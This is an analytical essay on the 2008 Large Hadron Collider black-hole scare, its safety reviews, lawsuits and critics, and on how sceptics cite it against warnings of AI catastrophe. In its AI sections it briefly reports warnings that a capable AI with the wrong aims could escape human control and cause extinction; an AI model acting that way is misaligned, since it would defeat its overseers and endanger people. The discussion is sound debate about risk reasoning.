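# The Large Hadron Collider black-hole scare as an argument against AI risk warnings

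## The collider scare from 1999 to today

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. Before it started in September 2008, a few critics warned that it might make a black hole that would consume the Earth, and some of them sued to stop it. Physicists replied that there was no real danger. The collider ran, and no such disaster occurred. People who doubt that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe now often cite the episode as an earlier alarm of the same kind. How good that comparison is depends a good deal on the details of the collider story.

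### The machine and the feared disasters

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre tunnel about 100 metres underground. The beams cross at a few points, where some of the protons collide nearly head-on. Detectors the size of buildings, the largest being ATLAS and CMS, record the debris. Physicists measure collision energy in teraelectronvolts (TeV). CERN designed the LHC for 14 TeV, 7 from each beam, about seven times what the strongest earlier machine could reach. This is a huge amount of energy for protons, but in CERN's own safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compare it to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. The collision is unusual because it packs that energy into a tiny space. The LHC also collides lead nuclei for part of its running time.

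A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape. Any mass becomes one if it is compressed into a ball of radius R = 2GM/c², where M is the mass, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. The black holes that astronomers know are heavier than the Sun, while a micro black hole would be far smaller than an atom. For a 14 TeV collision, with all the energy counted as mass, R is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰ metres, roughly thirty powers of ten below the shortest distances the LHC can probe. On Einstein's theory of gravity alone, the LHC therefore cannot make a black hole. The fear depends on a further assumption, that space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. In some such theories, gravity is weak at ordinary distances because it spreads into the extra dimensions, but it becomes strong at the distances of an LHC collision,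 so a black hole needs much less compression to form.

If the collider did make a micro black hole, it should not last. In 1974 Stephen Hawking argued that black holes emit radiation. In quantum theory, pairs of particles form all the time in empty space, and at the edge of a black hole one member of a pair can fall in while the other escapes. The escaping particle carries off energy, so the hole loses mass. The temperature of this Hawking radiation is T = hc³/(16π²GMk), where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. Because the temperature is inversely proportional to the hole's mass M, small holes are hot and radiate fast. A hole with the mass of the Sun would be within a ten-millionth of a degree of absolute zero and last almost forever, while a micro black hole should vanish before it reached the wall of the detector. Physicists broadly accept the prediction, but Ellis and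 colleagues grant that no experiment has been sensitive enough to find direct evidence for it, and much of the later dispute was about this lack of evidence.

Strangelets are a separate worry, mainly about collisions of heavy nuclei. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark. If strangelets can exist and are stable, one with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter one after another. The astronomer Martin Rees described the end state as a dense, inert sphere about a hundred metres across where the Earth had been.

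Vacuum decay would be worse still. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower state, and that region would grow until it had destroyed the Earth and potentially the whole universe. Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut raised this possibility in the early 1980s. Opponents of the LHC later also warned of magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which might break up protons) and an explosion of the liquid helium that cools the magnets.

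Physicists answered nearly all of these fears with the cosmic-ray argument, which holds that particles from space have been striking the Earth and the stars at higher energies than the LHC's for billions of years without destroying them.

### Brookhaven, 1999

The scare began in 1999 with a machine older and weaker than the LHC, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. While Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start it, a reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create black holes. The magazine printed his letter in its July issue with a reply by Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed the black holes but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the machine might produce strangelets (Johnson, 2009). He thought a strangelet disaster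 "not plausible", but the press took up the story. *The Black Hole Case*, a detailed history of the affair by Johnson, an American law professor, notes the irony that a physicist set off the strangelet alarm while trying to quiet one about black holes.

The *Sunday Times* in London ran the story on 18 July, and American outlets followed. *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC*, a 2012 Scientific American blog post, retells an anecdote from that summer in which a reporter called Brookhaven to ask whether RHIC had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane. The post expresses hope that the anecdote is apocryphal.

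Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, which they finished on 28 September 1999. They rejected the strangelet scenario based on theory and cosmic-ray evidence. They found the forces at RHIC so many powers of ten too weak to create a black hole that they saw no use in refining the estimate, and they called a dangerous collider "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Three theorists writing at CERN also judged RHIC safe. Wagner sued unsuccessfully in San Francisco and New York, and RHIC began operating in 2000.

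### Extra dimensions and two safety reviews

The four Brookhaven physicists' assurance about black holes assumed that space has three dimensions, which they had no particular reason to question. It lasted about two years. In 2001 two pairs of theorists, Steven Giddings with Scott Thomas and Savas Dimopoulos with Greg Landsberg, worked out what would follow if space had more dimensions. In some of these models the LHC, then under construction, would make black holes, perhaps one every second. The theorists were not warning of a danger. Physicists who wrote about these micro black holes, which would evaporate in a spray of particles, mostly hoped to see one because it would be a spectacular discovery.

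CERN asked a panel of six physicists to look at the safety question again, and the panel reported in 2003. It accepted that the LHC would produce black holes under the new theories, but concluded that they presented no "conceivable risk" because Hawking radiation would make them evaporate too fast to do harm. A year later William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory of black-hole radiation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that "whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation remains an open question". Wagner seized on the sentence. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

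In 2007 CERN set up a second group of five theorists, most of them on its own staff, and published their review in June 2008. A long paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the group, accompanied the review and examined what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate, a question the 2003 panel had not needed to consider. They argued that in some cases the black holes would grow too slowly to be dangerous, and that in others the survival of certain dense stars showed there was no danger. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists, endorsed the review, as did the particle-physics division of the American Physical Society.

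Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, is suspicious of this sequence, though he says plainly that none of it makes the LHC dangerous. He writes that each time theory undermined a safety argument, the physicists abandoned it and produced another for the same conclusion. He also cites a remark by John Ellis, first author of the 2008 review, that the safety reviews were a "foregone conclusion", by which Ellis meant that the cosmic-ray argument settles each new speculation in the end. The suspicion has some basis, since the confident 1999 statement about future colliders turned out to be wrong within two years. But Johnson overstates the case when he says that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation. The 2008 review still gives rapid decay as the expected fate of any micro black hole and adds the astronomical evidence in case that expectation is wrong.

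### The summer of 2008

Few people outside physics followed any of this until 2008, when the collider's starting date came near. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that a black hole might consume the Earth in a little over five years. In August the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a more careful paper. He argued that Giddings and Mangano had not ruled out all risk, and proposed that CERN raise the collider's energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano replied to part of his paper within three weeks.

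The press gave more attention to the doomsday fears than to the physics. *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and *Time* all reported the fears, mostly alongside physicists' assurances. Members of the LHC team reported threatening e-mails and phone calls, including death threats. On 9 September Romania's small Conservative Party demonstrated outside the European Commission's office in Bucharest to demand a halt. In India a sixteen-year-old girl killed herself after a news channel broadcast predictions of doom. In a talk to CERN staff that August, Ellis mentioned an opinion poll in which, according to Johnson, most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. So the fear extended beyond a few eccentrics, although few people made a technical case for it.

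### In the courts

Opponents of the LHC tried courts in several countries and lost in all of them, for quite different reasons.

- **Switzerland.** A suit against CERN itself failed in 2008 because treaties give CERN immunity from legal process in its host countries.
- **European Court of Human Rights.** The applicants in Strasbourg, in a case that named Austria as the respondent, asked for interim measures to stop the start-up. The court refused in a short e-mail of 29 August 2008 and gave no reasons.
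- **Hawaii.** On 21 March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without a lawyer, sued CERN and its American partners, including the US Department of Energy. They invoked the National Environmental Policy Act, which obliges federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. On 26 September Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case. American funding and participation, she held, did not tie the LHC closely enough to the federal government for the Act to apply, so her court had no jurisdiction. An appeal failed in August 2010.
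- **Germany.** A German woman tried to force her government to use its seat at CERN to prevent operation at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court turned her down in February 2010 without a hearing, on the ground that the opponents had not offered plausible evidence for their theories. She tried again in the administrative courts, lost in Cologne in January 2011, and lost her appeal in October 2012.

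The courts decided these lawsuits mostly on jurisdiction, so the rulings provide little evidence that the fear was baseless. Judge Gillmor wrote that "this extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics. She did not call the claim absurd. Only the German constitutional court addressed the substance, and it found that the plaintiff lacked plausible evidence. No judge heard rival experts and then declared the LHC safe.

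### The machine starts

On 10 September 2008 operators sent the first protons around the full ring. Much of the press treated this as the day the feared disaster could happen, but the beams did not collide. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed during a test, and the resulting arc punctured the helium enclosure. About six tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel within minutes, with enough force to tear magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor. The accident, which had nothing to do with black holes, damaged 53 magnet units and delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

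The first collisions came in November 2009, at low energy. On 30 March 2010 the LHC collided protons at 7 TeV, a record but only half its design energy. CERN raised the energy to 8 TeV in 2012, the year ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, then to 13 TeV in 2015 and 13.6 TeV in 2022. The machine has never run at the full 14 TeV. CERN raised the energy in stages because of the magnets, but the result is close to what Plaga had asked for.

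The detector teams looked for black holes from the beginning. One that evaporated as Hawking predicted would be hard to miss, because it would burst into many energetic particles of all kinds, flying in every direction. CMS published its first search in December 2010, using 7 TeV data, and found no excess of such events. Under the models it tested, this ruled out black holes lighter than about 3.5 to 4.5 TeV. Later searches by ATLAS and CMS at 13 TeV also found none and raised the limits to roughly 9 or 10 TeV, again depending on the model. The LHC has found no other sign of the extra dimensions the scenario depended on. The black-hole searches assume that the hole evaporates, which is the harmless case. A hole that did not evaporate would produce no burst and, if detected at all, would appear as energy missing from the collision.

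According to CERN's timetable, the latest run ended in the summer of 2026 and the collider will stay off until about 2030 while engineers install an upgrade. The upgrade will greatly increase the number of collisions but hardly change their energy.

People who warn about AI risk say that companies may soon build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such systems pursue the aims their makers intend. They say a capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. Some add that people could deliberately use these systems to cause mass death, for instance by designing a pathogen.

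## How the collider case is used against AI warnings

A common reply to warnings of AI catastrophe is that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. Sceptics who use the collider argument make a version of this reply. They say the warnings deserve little belief because they resemble the LHC alarm, which was false. Few sceptics have made the argument in print under their own names, and it can mean several different things.

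### The collider in print

The best-known essay to use the LHC against prophecies of doom is *Apocalypse Not Now*, a 2013 opinion piece in Project Syndicate by the physicist Tony Rothman, which does not mention AI. Rothman grouped the black-hole fear with the strangelet fear at Brookhaven, the Y2K computer bug and the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. He thought they shared "roughly the same level of absurdity". His main complaint was that nobody has to answer for a failed prophecy. The prophets go quiet, he wrote, until they see another chance to catch the public's attention. He believed that scares were becoming more frequent, and he blamed cranks, a dozen of whom wrote to him each time he published a scientific essay, and journalists who gave the cranks a platform because doom sells.

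Some of Rothman's examples weaken his argument by showing that judging warnings by how apocalyptic they sound leads to mistakes. He called Y2K a con, or at least a serious mistake, that cost the United States an estimated $300 billion, and he cited warnings about the year 2038 as a sign that the doomsayers had learned nothing. But both bugs are real. Many older computer systems store the time as a count of seconds since 1970, in a number with a fixed maximum size that the count will exceed in January 2038. How much of the Y2K spending was necessary is debatable, but engineers spent it on an actual defect, so Y2K is not comparable to the Mayan calendar scare.

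In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, the philosopher Derek Leben compares AI with the LHC. He begins with the objection that the LHC might destroy the Earth, which he calls "almost laughable", and notes that physicists dismissed it as extremely unlikely without declaring it impossible. He then asks how probable the end of humanity must be before it outweighs any benefit. He borrows an answer from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is rational to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward or punishment outweighs every finite consideration. By the same rule, even a tiny chance of losing everything would have been enough to stop the LHC, so Leben adds that a danger must cross a threshold of plausibility before it counts.

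Leben then contrasts AI with the collider. He writes that the black-hole fear may fall below the threshold while AI could lie above it, because scientists largely dismissed the collider fear, whereas several research institutes have spent millions of dollars studying the dangers of AI. He finds it "extremely credible" that AI is too dangerous to build, if one considers only what might happen when people build it. He rejects that conclusion because humanity might also die out for lack of AI. If both disasters are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel and the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter. The cancelling is doubtful, since it treats a one-in-a-thousand danger and a one-in-two danger as equal. Either way, Leben's case for building AI does not depend on the collider.

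### How common the comparison is

Sceptics had an obvious occasion to bring up the collider in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) replied in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In October, he called the episode a "panic" in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* and noted that Coxon's claims were not new.

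Others compared AI warnings with different fears from the past. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, reviewed a century of failed predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others expected the next war to wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, used the pandemic as his comparison. A September column on the Irish site TechCentral.ie listed grey goo, the idea that tiny self-copying machines might eat the biosphere, and "Frankenfood", a nickname for genetically modified crops. The columnist predicted that in thirty years someone would write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s.

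Earlier lists are similar. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis named famine, overpopulation and peak oil. Michael Shermer, who has long written about popular delusions, listed more than a dozen "existential" threats, from nuclear war and asteroid strikes to nanotechnology and Vladimir Putin. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, cited a 1946 warning from Einstein's committee of atomic scientists that nuclear weapons would destroy civilization. But four of Miron's six examples are predictions that a technology would come to little, such as a computer executive's 1977 remark that nobody needed a computer at home. If anything, those examples are evidence against expecting little from AI.

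Mueller, Lewis, Shermer, Miron and the TechCentral.ie columnist all leave the LHC off their lists. Academic reviews of AI scepticism also give it no prominence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) chose the three sceptical arguments they considered most popular: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real problem is human frailty, and that people will have checkpoints where they can intervene. The closest argument to the collider one in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) is a more general claim, mentioned in a footnote, that no catastrophe of this size has happened yet.

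Even well-known sceptics may prefer a different analogy. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, the AI pioneer compares fears of a sudden AI takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would put a thousand people on an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic. Early jets were dangerous, and engineers made them safe through decades of testing, whereas the collider never posed the black-hole danger people feared.

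People sometimes cite the LHC directly against AI warnings in informal arguments. In one online comment thread, a reader replied to an essayist who had described the LHC and AI as two gambles taken without asking the public. The reader argued that the collider had run since 2009 without incident, so the experts had been right, and that a catastrophe that never happened was poor support for fears of another. The same reader conceded that AI researchers are split over the risk of extinction. The comparison is uncommon among named authors, and nobody prominent seems to have based a whole argument on it.

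People who answer AI warnings with "remember the black holes" may mean that such alarms usually prove false, that the public should listen to the experts who dismiss them, that the fear of AI is a panic, or that false alarms do harm. Each claim needs different evidence, and a sceptic can accept one and reject the others.

### The track record

The track-record version treats the collider as one entry in a long list of failures.

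1. People have warned before that a new technology or experiment would destroy humanity, as they did about the LHC.
2. Those warnings were false alarms.
3. The warning about AI is a warning of the same kind.
4. If earlier warnings of a kind were all false, a new one of that kind is probably false.

Conclusion: the warning about AI is probably false.

The argument can claim only that AI warnings are probably wrong. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, reports hearing a cruder version at conferences, that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore cannot do so in future. He thinks this hardly merits refutation. He is right about "cannot", but the version above claims less and deserves a proper answer.

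Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than the lists suggest. A warning is a false alarm only if the danger did not exist, not if people averted a real danger or it happened not to strike. Lewis treats the fear of AI as the newest of many panics and holds that every earlier one was mistaken. But in the next paragraph he says that global nuclear war did pose a real existential threat, and he calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built that could cause such a catastrophe. Mueller's list, by contrast, relies heavily on nuclear fears. He also approves of a newspaper's remark that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which suggests that some of his alarms may have concerned real dangers. The LHC supports the sceptic's argument better because physicists had reasons to think the danger did not exist at all, which makes it a much clearer false alarm than the Cold War.

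The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Statisticians call the set of past cases to which they compare a new one a reference class, and the LHC alarm belongs to several. It was a warning of human extinction, a warning about a physics experiment, and a warning that specialists in the field rejected. The AI warning is clearly a warning of extinction, but it is not about a physics experiment, and whether specialists reject it is disputed. A sceptic has to explain why the prediction of extinction is the feature that matters, when the reasons people gave for the two fears have almost nothing in common. Even then, the collider is only one case, and a series of such cases would support the argument only as far as we can learn about new alarms from past ones.

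Mueller also writes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who put the danger at 10 per cent will be able to claim that they were 90 per cent right. The jibe has some force, because it is hard to hold anyone to a forecast that survival cannot disprove. But this also limits what the track record can show against such warnings. If a 10 per cent estimate is accurate, no disaster happens nine times out of ten, so survival alone does not make the warning a false alarm.

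### Deference to experts

People who use the deference version do not need a long list, because they treat the collider case as a model for how the public should settle such questions.

1. When critics warned that the LHC could destroy the Earth, the experts in the field rejected the warning.
2. The experts were right.
3. Experts in AI reject the warning about AI.
4. Where the experts in a field reject a warning about it, other people should believe the experts.

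Conclusion: other people should disbelieve the warning about AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which the commenter gave up by conceding that AI researchers are split. The TechCentral.ie columnist similarly admits that the loudest alarms now come from AI's own architects, and calls this a "genuinely new development worth watching". Leben used the same difference to distinguish AI from the collider. If the experts in a field disagree, the public can't apply premise 4 without a way to decide whose opinion should count.

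In his September article, Ball argues that working in the AI industry makes a person a less reliable commentator, because insiders absorb the industry's exaggerated view of its own products. In October he complained that journalists assume the people who make a technology must know best. He may be right, but most members of the 2008 safety group were on CERN's staff, and critics of the LHC objected on the same grounds. Anyone who wants to trust insiders about the collider and distrust them about AI needs a principle that distinguishes the two cases. One possible difference is that the physicists were defending their machine and had published calculations that outsiders could check, while the AI insiders are warning about theirs. This does not obviously favour the sceptic, because a warning against one's own product is normally more credible than an assurance about it, though Ball would answer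 that talk of extinction flatters the product.

Rothman would not have accepted the deference version even for the LHC. In 2008 Grigory Vilkovisky, a Russian physicist, said he had proved, contrary to Hawking, that a black hole stops radiating once it has lost about half its mass. Rothman wrote at the time that, if this were correct, black holes made at CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously". He meant as objects of study, but readers thought he meant as a threat. He was more annoyed that the online argument that followed was about his and Vilkovisky's credentials, and that hardly anyone asked whether Vilkovisky was right. He wrote that only data, principles and mathematics matter in science, not pronouncements from authority.

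### Panic

The psychological version is about why people believe in the danger.

1. The LHC alarm spread because people fear what is new, poorly understood and beyond their control, and because stories about the end of the world attract attention. There was no danger behind it.
2. The AI alarm has the same marks.
3. The same causes are therefore enough to explain why people believe in the AI danger, even if it does not exist.
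4. A belief that would have spread with or without a danger is not evidence of the danger.

Conclusion: the spread of belief in an AI catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming.

Sceptics have a good deal of material for the first two premises. Discover's *Letter to LHC scientists you are evil and dangerous* describes people who phoned CERN in tears to beg it to stop the project, and others who e-mailed to ask for a promise that the world would not end the following week. On AI, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis: "We tolerate risks that we’re used to but fear the new ones." He gives the example that people see aeroplanes as more dangerous than cars, although aeroplanes are safer. He says AI provokes great concern because people neither understand it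 nor feel in control of it.

Lewis adds causes specific to recent decades. He thinks nuclear war gave popular culture a template for stories about uncontrolled science threatening humanity, and that events such as the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis weakened people's faith that their societies can manage change. The internet then rewards whoever tells the most frightening story. The TechCentral.ie column cites a 1999 paper in *Science* by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of press coverage predicted public fear of a technology better than the actual risk did. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, the AI researcher François Chollet goes further and describes the believers as an "eschatological" cult, meaning one organised around the end of the world.

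Even if all of this is true, it shows only that belief in the danger is not evidence for it. Many sceptics want to conclude that there is no danger, but that does not follow, because the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true.

How far a public panic about AI should change someone's estimate of the danger depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the panic is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a panic had a 60 per cent chance of breaking out either way. The ratio would be 1, and someone who had put the danger at one in ten should leave it there. If the chance were only 40 per cent when the danger was imaginary, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate should rise to about one in seven. The panic would count against the danger only if people panicked more readily when there was nothing to fear, and Hammitt's remark about new risks gives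 no reason to think they do. It shows that people are poor at ranking dangers, which is a reason to ignore the level of public fear and look at the evidence directly.

Disbelief in AI risk can be explained psychologically too. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that when people do not know what a new technology will do, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell calls this an ad hominem argument and replies that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both raised concerns about thinking machines, were hardly ignorant of the subject. But he then does something similar, suggesting that AI researchers who deny the risk do so out of tribalism, an instinct to defend their field against what they see as attacks. Russell may be right about the researchers and Etzioni about the public, but neither explanation would show how dangerous AI is.

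Some sceptics accept this limit. LeCun, in The Decoder's article, holds that a risk should not be dismissed just because it causes fear. A second column on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, grants that extreme worries are "not a sign of being wrong" but argues that language models have no minds and cannot decide to wipe anyone out. That argument is about AI itself, and better evidence about AI's capabilities could support or refute it.

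### The cost of alarms

The cost version ends in advice about how to behave, where the others end in a claim about what to believe.

1. The LHC alarm did harm and protected nobody, because there was no danger.
2. Warnings of an AI catastrophe also do harm.
3. They also protect nobody, because there is no danger.
4. People should not encourage warnings that do harm and protect nobody.

Conclusion: people should not encourage warnings of an AI catastrophe.

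The collider alarm did use up money and researchers' time. Rothman estimates that the lawsuits cost millions of dollars and argues that doomsday scenarios drew attention away from more serious matters, such as securing nuclear power plants and making biological research safer. In a talk reported by Physics World, John Ellis said that his colleagues had taken "months" out of their research to work out how the tiny black holes would behave. That work had some value, because the earlier safety case had relied on the holes evaporating.

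For AI, the harm that sceptics mention most is bad policy. Lewis fears that exaggerated warnings will lead to rules that stifle economies and hurt poorer people more than elites. Lind argues that existing law, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI. Others say the warnings distract from the harm AI already does, but Swoboda and colleagues found the evidence for this weak. They examined, for example, the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused the rise. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. They add that more investment would not necessarily distract from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them.

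The cost version depends most on premise 3, and evidence that warnings do harm cannot support that premise. Whether a fire alarm was worth emptying a theatre for depends on whether there was a fire. A sceptic therefore has to support premise 3 with the track record, the experts or a direct argument about AI, and the cost version then adds a reason to care whether the premise is true but no reason to believe it. The sceptic could instead drop premise 3 and argue that the warnings do too much harm even if there is some danger, but that would require an estimate of how large the danger is and how much the warnings would reduce it.

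Rothman's remedy was less dismissive than his tone. He suggested that prophets of doom should have to forfeit at least a bottle of champagne when they are wrong. But he also thought ordinary courts were unfit to settle such disputes, and he proposed an international tribunal, modeled on the one in The Hague, that would appoint an impartial panel for each case. The panel would have to hear the evidence for a warning before calling the warning nonsense.

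## Who raised each alarm and who dismissed it

According to the deference version of the collider argument, the public should side with the experts because the experts were right about the LHC. One reply is that outsiders raised the alarm about the collider, while some of the people who warn about AI helped to invent it. An insider here is anyone with working knowledge of the technology, whether or not its builders employ them. Most of the people who called the LHC dangerous were outsiders, but several working physicists criticised the safety case, and many AI insiders reject the warning about AI.

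### The people who called the LHC dangerous

Walter Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter about RHIC and sued over the LHC in 2008, had some relevant training. According to the *New York Times*, he had studied physics and worked on cosmic rays at the University of California, Berkeley, then earned a law doctorate and become a radiation safety officer for the Veterans Administration. He was not a particle theorist and relied on other people's papers. In a 2009 interview for the comedy programme *The Daily Show*, he put the odds of disaster at one in two because it would either happen or not, reasoning that would give any event an even chance.

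His fellow plaintiff, Luis Sancho, told the court in Hawaii in an affidavit, cited by Johnson, that he was a "leading researcher in the field of Time Theory", which physicists do not recognise as a field.

Otto Rössler, who died in October 2026, was a serious scientist in other subjects. He trained in immunology, helped pioneer chaos theory, published more than 300 papers and held professorships in subjects from chemistry to theoretical physics. His main paper on the LHC contained three smiley faces, and two major journals rejected his work. Rössler expected this, writing that the warning came "from a group almost devoid of credentials in the field" and that it might take years to get a fair hearing.

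CERN's scientists never formally answered Rössler. Instead, CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, a specialist in gravity at a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment, and he judged the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, away from its science pages. Johnson suspects that CERN wanted to keep Rössler at a distance from the physics. Even so, Nicolai was a better referee than a member of the LHC project would have been, since he did not work at CERN and gravity was his field.

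Johnson found nobody within particle physics who publicly said that the LHC might be unsafe, so the claim that outsiders raised the alarm is correct. Some of the machine's defenders considered that enough to dismiss the critics. In his August 2008 talk to CERN staff, John Ellis called the critics "nuts" and hinted that Wagner was suing for money, although Wagner had asked for an injunction, not damages. The physicist and broadcaster Brian Cox used a coarser word. The insults did little harm in Wagner's case, but they made it easy to overlook some other critics who made valid points.

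### The scientists who doubted the safety case

Better-qualified critics claimed much less. Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist at the University of Rome, had been secretary general of Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. In a 2000 article, he wrote that the safety reports on RHIC sometimes seemed "biased towards allaying fears". After discussing the matter privately with colleagues, he thought most of them cared more about how a statement would look to the public than about whether it was fully objective.

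Calogero complained about candour but agreed with the physicists about black holes, writing that simple calculations definitely ruled them out at RHIC. Like the Brookhaven physicists, he assumed that space has three dimensions. He was independent, distinguished and suspicious, and he missed the gap too, which counts against the idea that independent experts would have caught it.

The four physicists who reported to Brookhaven in 1999 on the safety of RHIC had theoretical reasons for thinking strangelets harmless, but they also used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper limits on the probability of a disaster. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent recounted in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that one set of assumptions gave a limit of about one in ten thousand over the machine's ten-year run, which the four described as leaving "a comfortable margin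 of error". Kent remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public by saying that about a one-in-ten-thousand limit on the probability of destroying the Earth, and he suspected the four had simply been confused.

After Kent complained, the revised report left out the reassuring descriptions and explicitly left open what level of risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the American government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected report. Kent did not say that RHIC or the LHC was dangerous, and he accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. He wanted institutions to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

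Rainer Plaga had been an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Physics before he became a civil servant in Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. He wrote his 2008 paper in a private capacity. He called the work of Giddings and Mangano "excellent", and argued only that it left "a residual catastrophic risk", because their astronomical evidence might not rule out some kinds of black hole. His suggested precautions would have let the LHC run. Giddings and Mangano replied coldly and accused him of misquoting them. Johnson looked up the misquotation and found that Plaga had dropped the word "or" from a sentence, which if anything made their paper look slightly more persuasive. Giddings and Mangano did not respond to one of Plaga's two main arguments.

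Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, publicized the doomsday scenarios more than any other eminent scientist. But when he and Piet Hut raised the possibility of vacuum decay in the 1980s, they also showed, as Kent notes, that colliders were far less likely to trigger it than natural collisions in the part of the universe whose past could have affected ours. In 2018 British tabloids seized on a passage about colliders in his new book. The technology site Gizmodo published a rebuttal that described him as pushing a "much-debunked doomsday theory" and pointed out that he was not affiliated with CERN.

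That rebuttal quoted two physicists who worked on the LHC, Freya Blekman and Clara Nellist. Blekman said that the particles Rees described would be easier to make at lower energies, so earlier machines and the LHC itself had already excluded them. Nellist gave the cosmic-ray argument. Gizmodo counted Rees's lack of a connection with CERN against him, though it could also be seen as a sign of independence, and the other two physicists' work on the LHC as a possible conflict of interest. Their arguments were still good. Anyone could follow Blekman's without trusting her, and where she worked had no bearing on whether it was right.

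### Physicists judging their own machine

Johnson, the law professor, argues that everyone competent to judge the LHC had a stake in it. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and Johnson writes that the other half were an extended network of their friends and acquaintances. He cites the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied the particle physics community and found it close-knit and restrictive. Even Giddings, who was not at CERN while he worked on the key 2008 paper, was due to take up a visiting post there.

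The physicists also had a recent reason to fear for their projects. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine much larger than the LHC, after spending $2 billion on its construction in Texas. Some of its supporters blamed quarrels among physicists, and Johnson thinks the field learned to stand together. At an Oxford conference in 2008, Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

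Johnson sees a sign of this pressure in how the safety claim grew stronger, though the evidence had not changed. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". The safety group, relying on their paper, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the group's work "proof" and said it excluded any possibility of danger.

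The committee's report still carries some weight. One of its five authors was Gerard 't Hooft, a Dutch Nobel laureate in theoretical physics whose reputation did not depend on the LHC. The physicists and their families would also have died if the collider had destroyed the Earth. Johnson acknowledges this when he describes every potential expert witness as torn between a career in science and a fear of falling into the abyss. Protecting a career is a poor reason to hide a one-in-ten chance of dying, but it might well lead someone to round one in a million down to zero, which is roughly the kind of exaggeration Johnson documents. The conflict of interest therefore justifies distrusting the word "proof" but is only a weak reason to suspect a serious danger.

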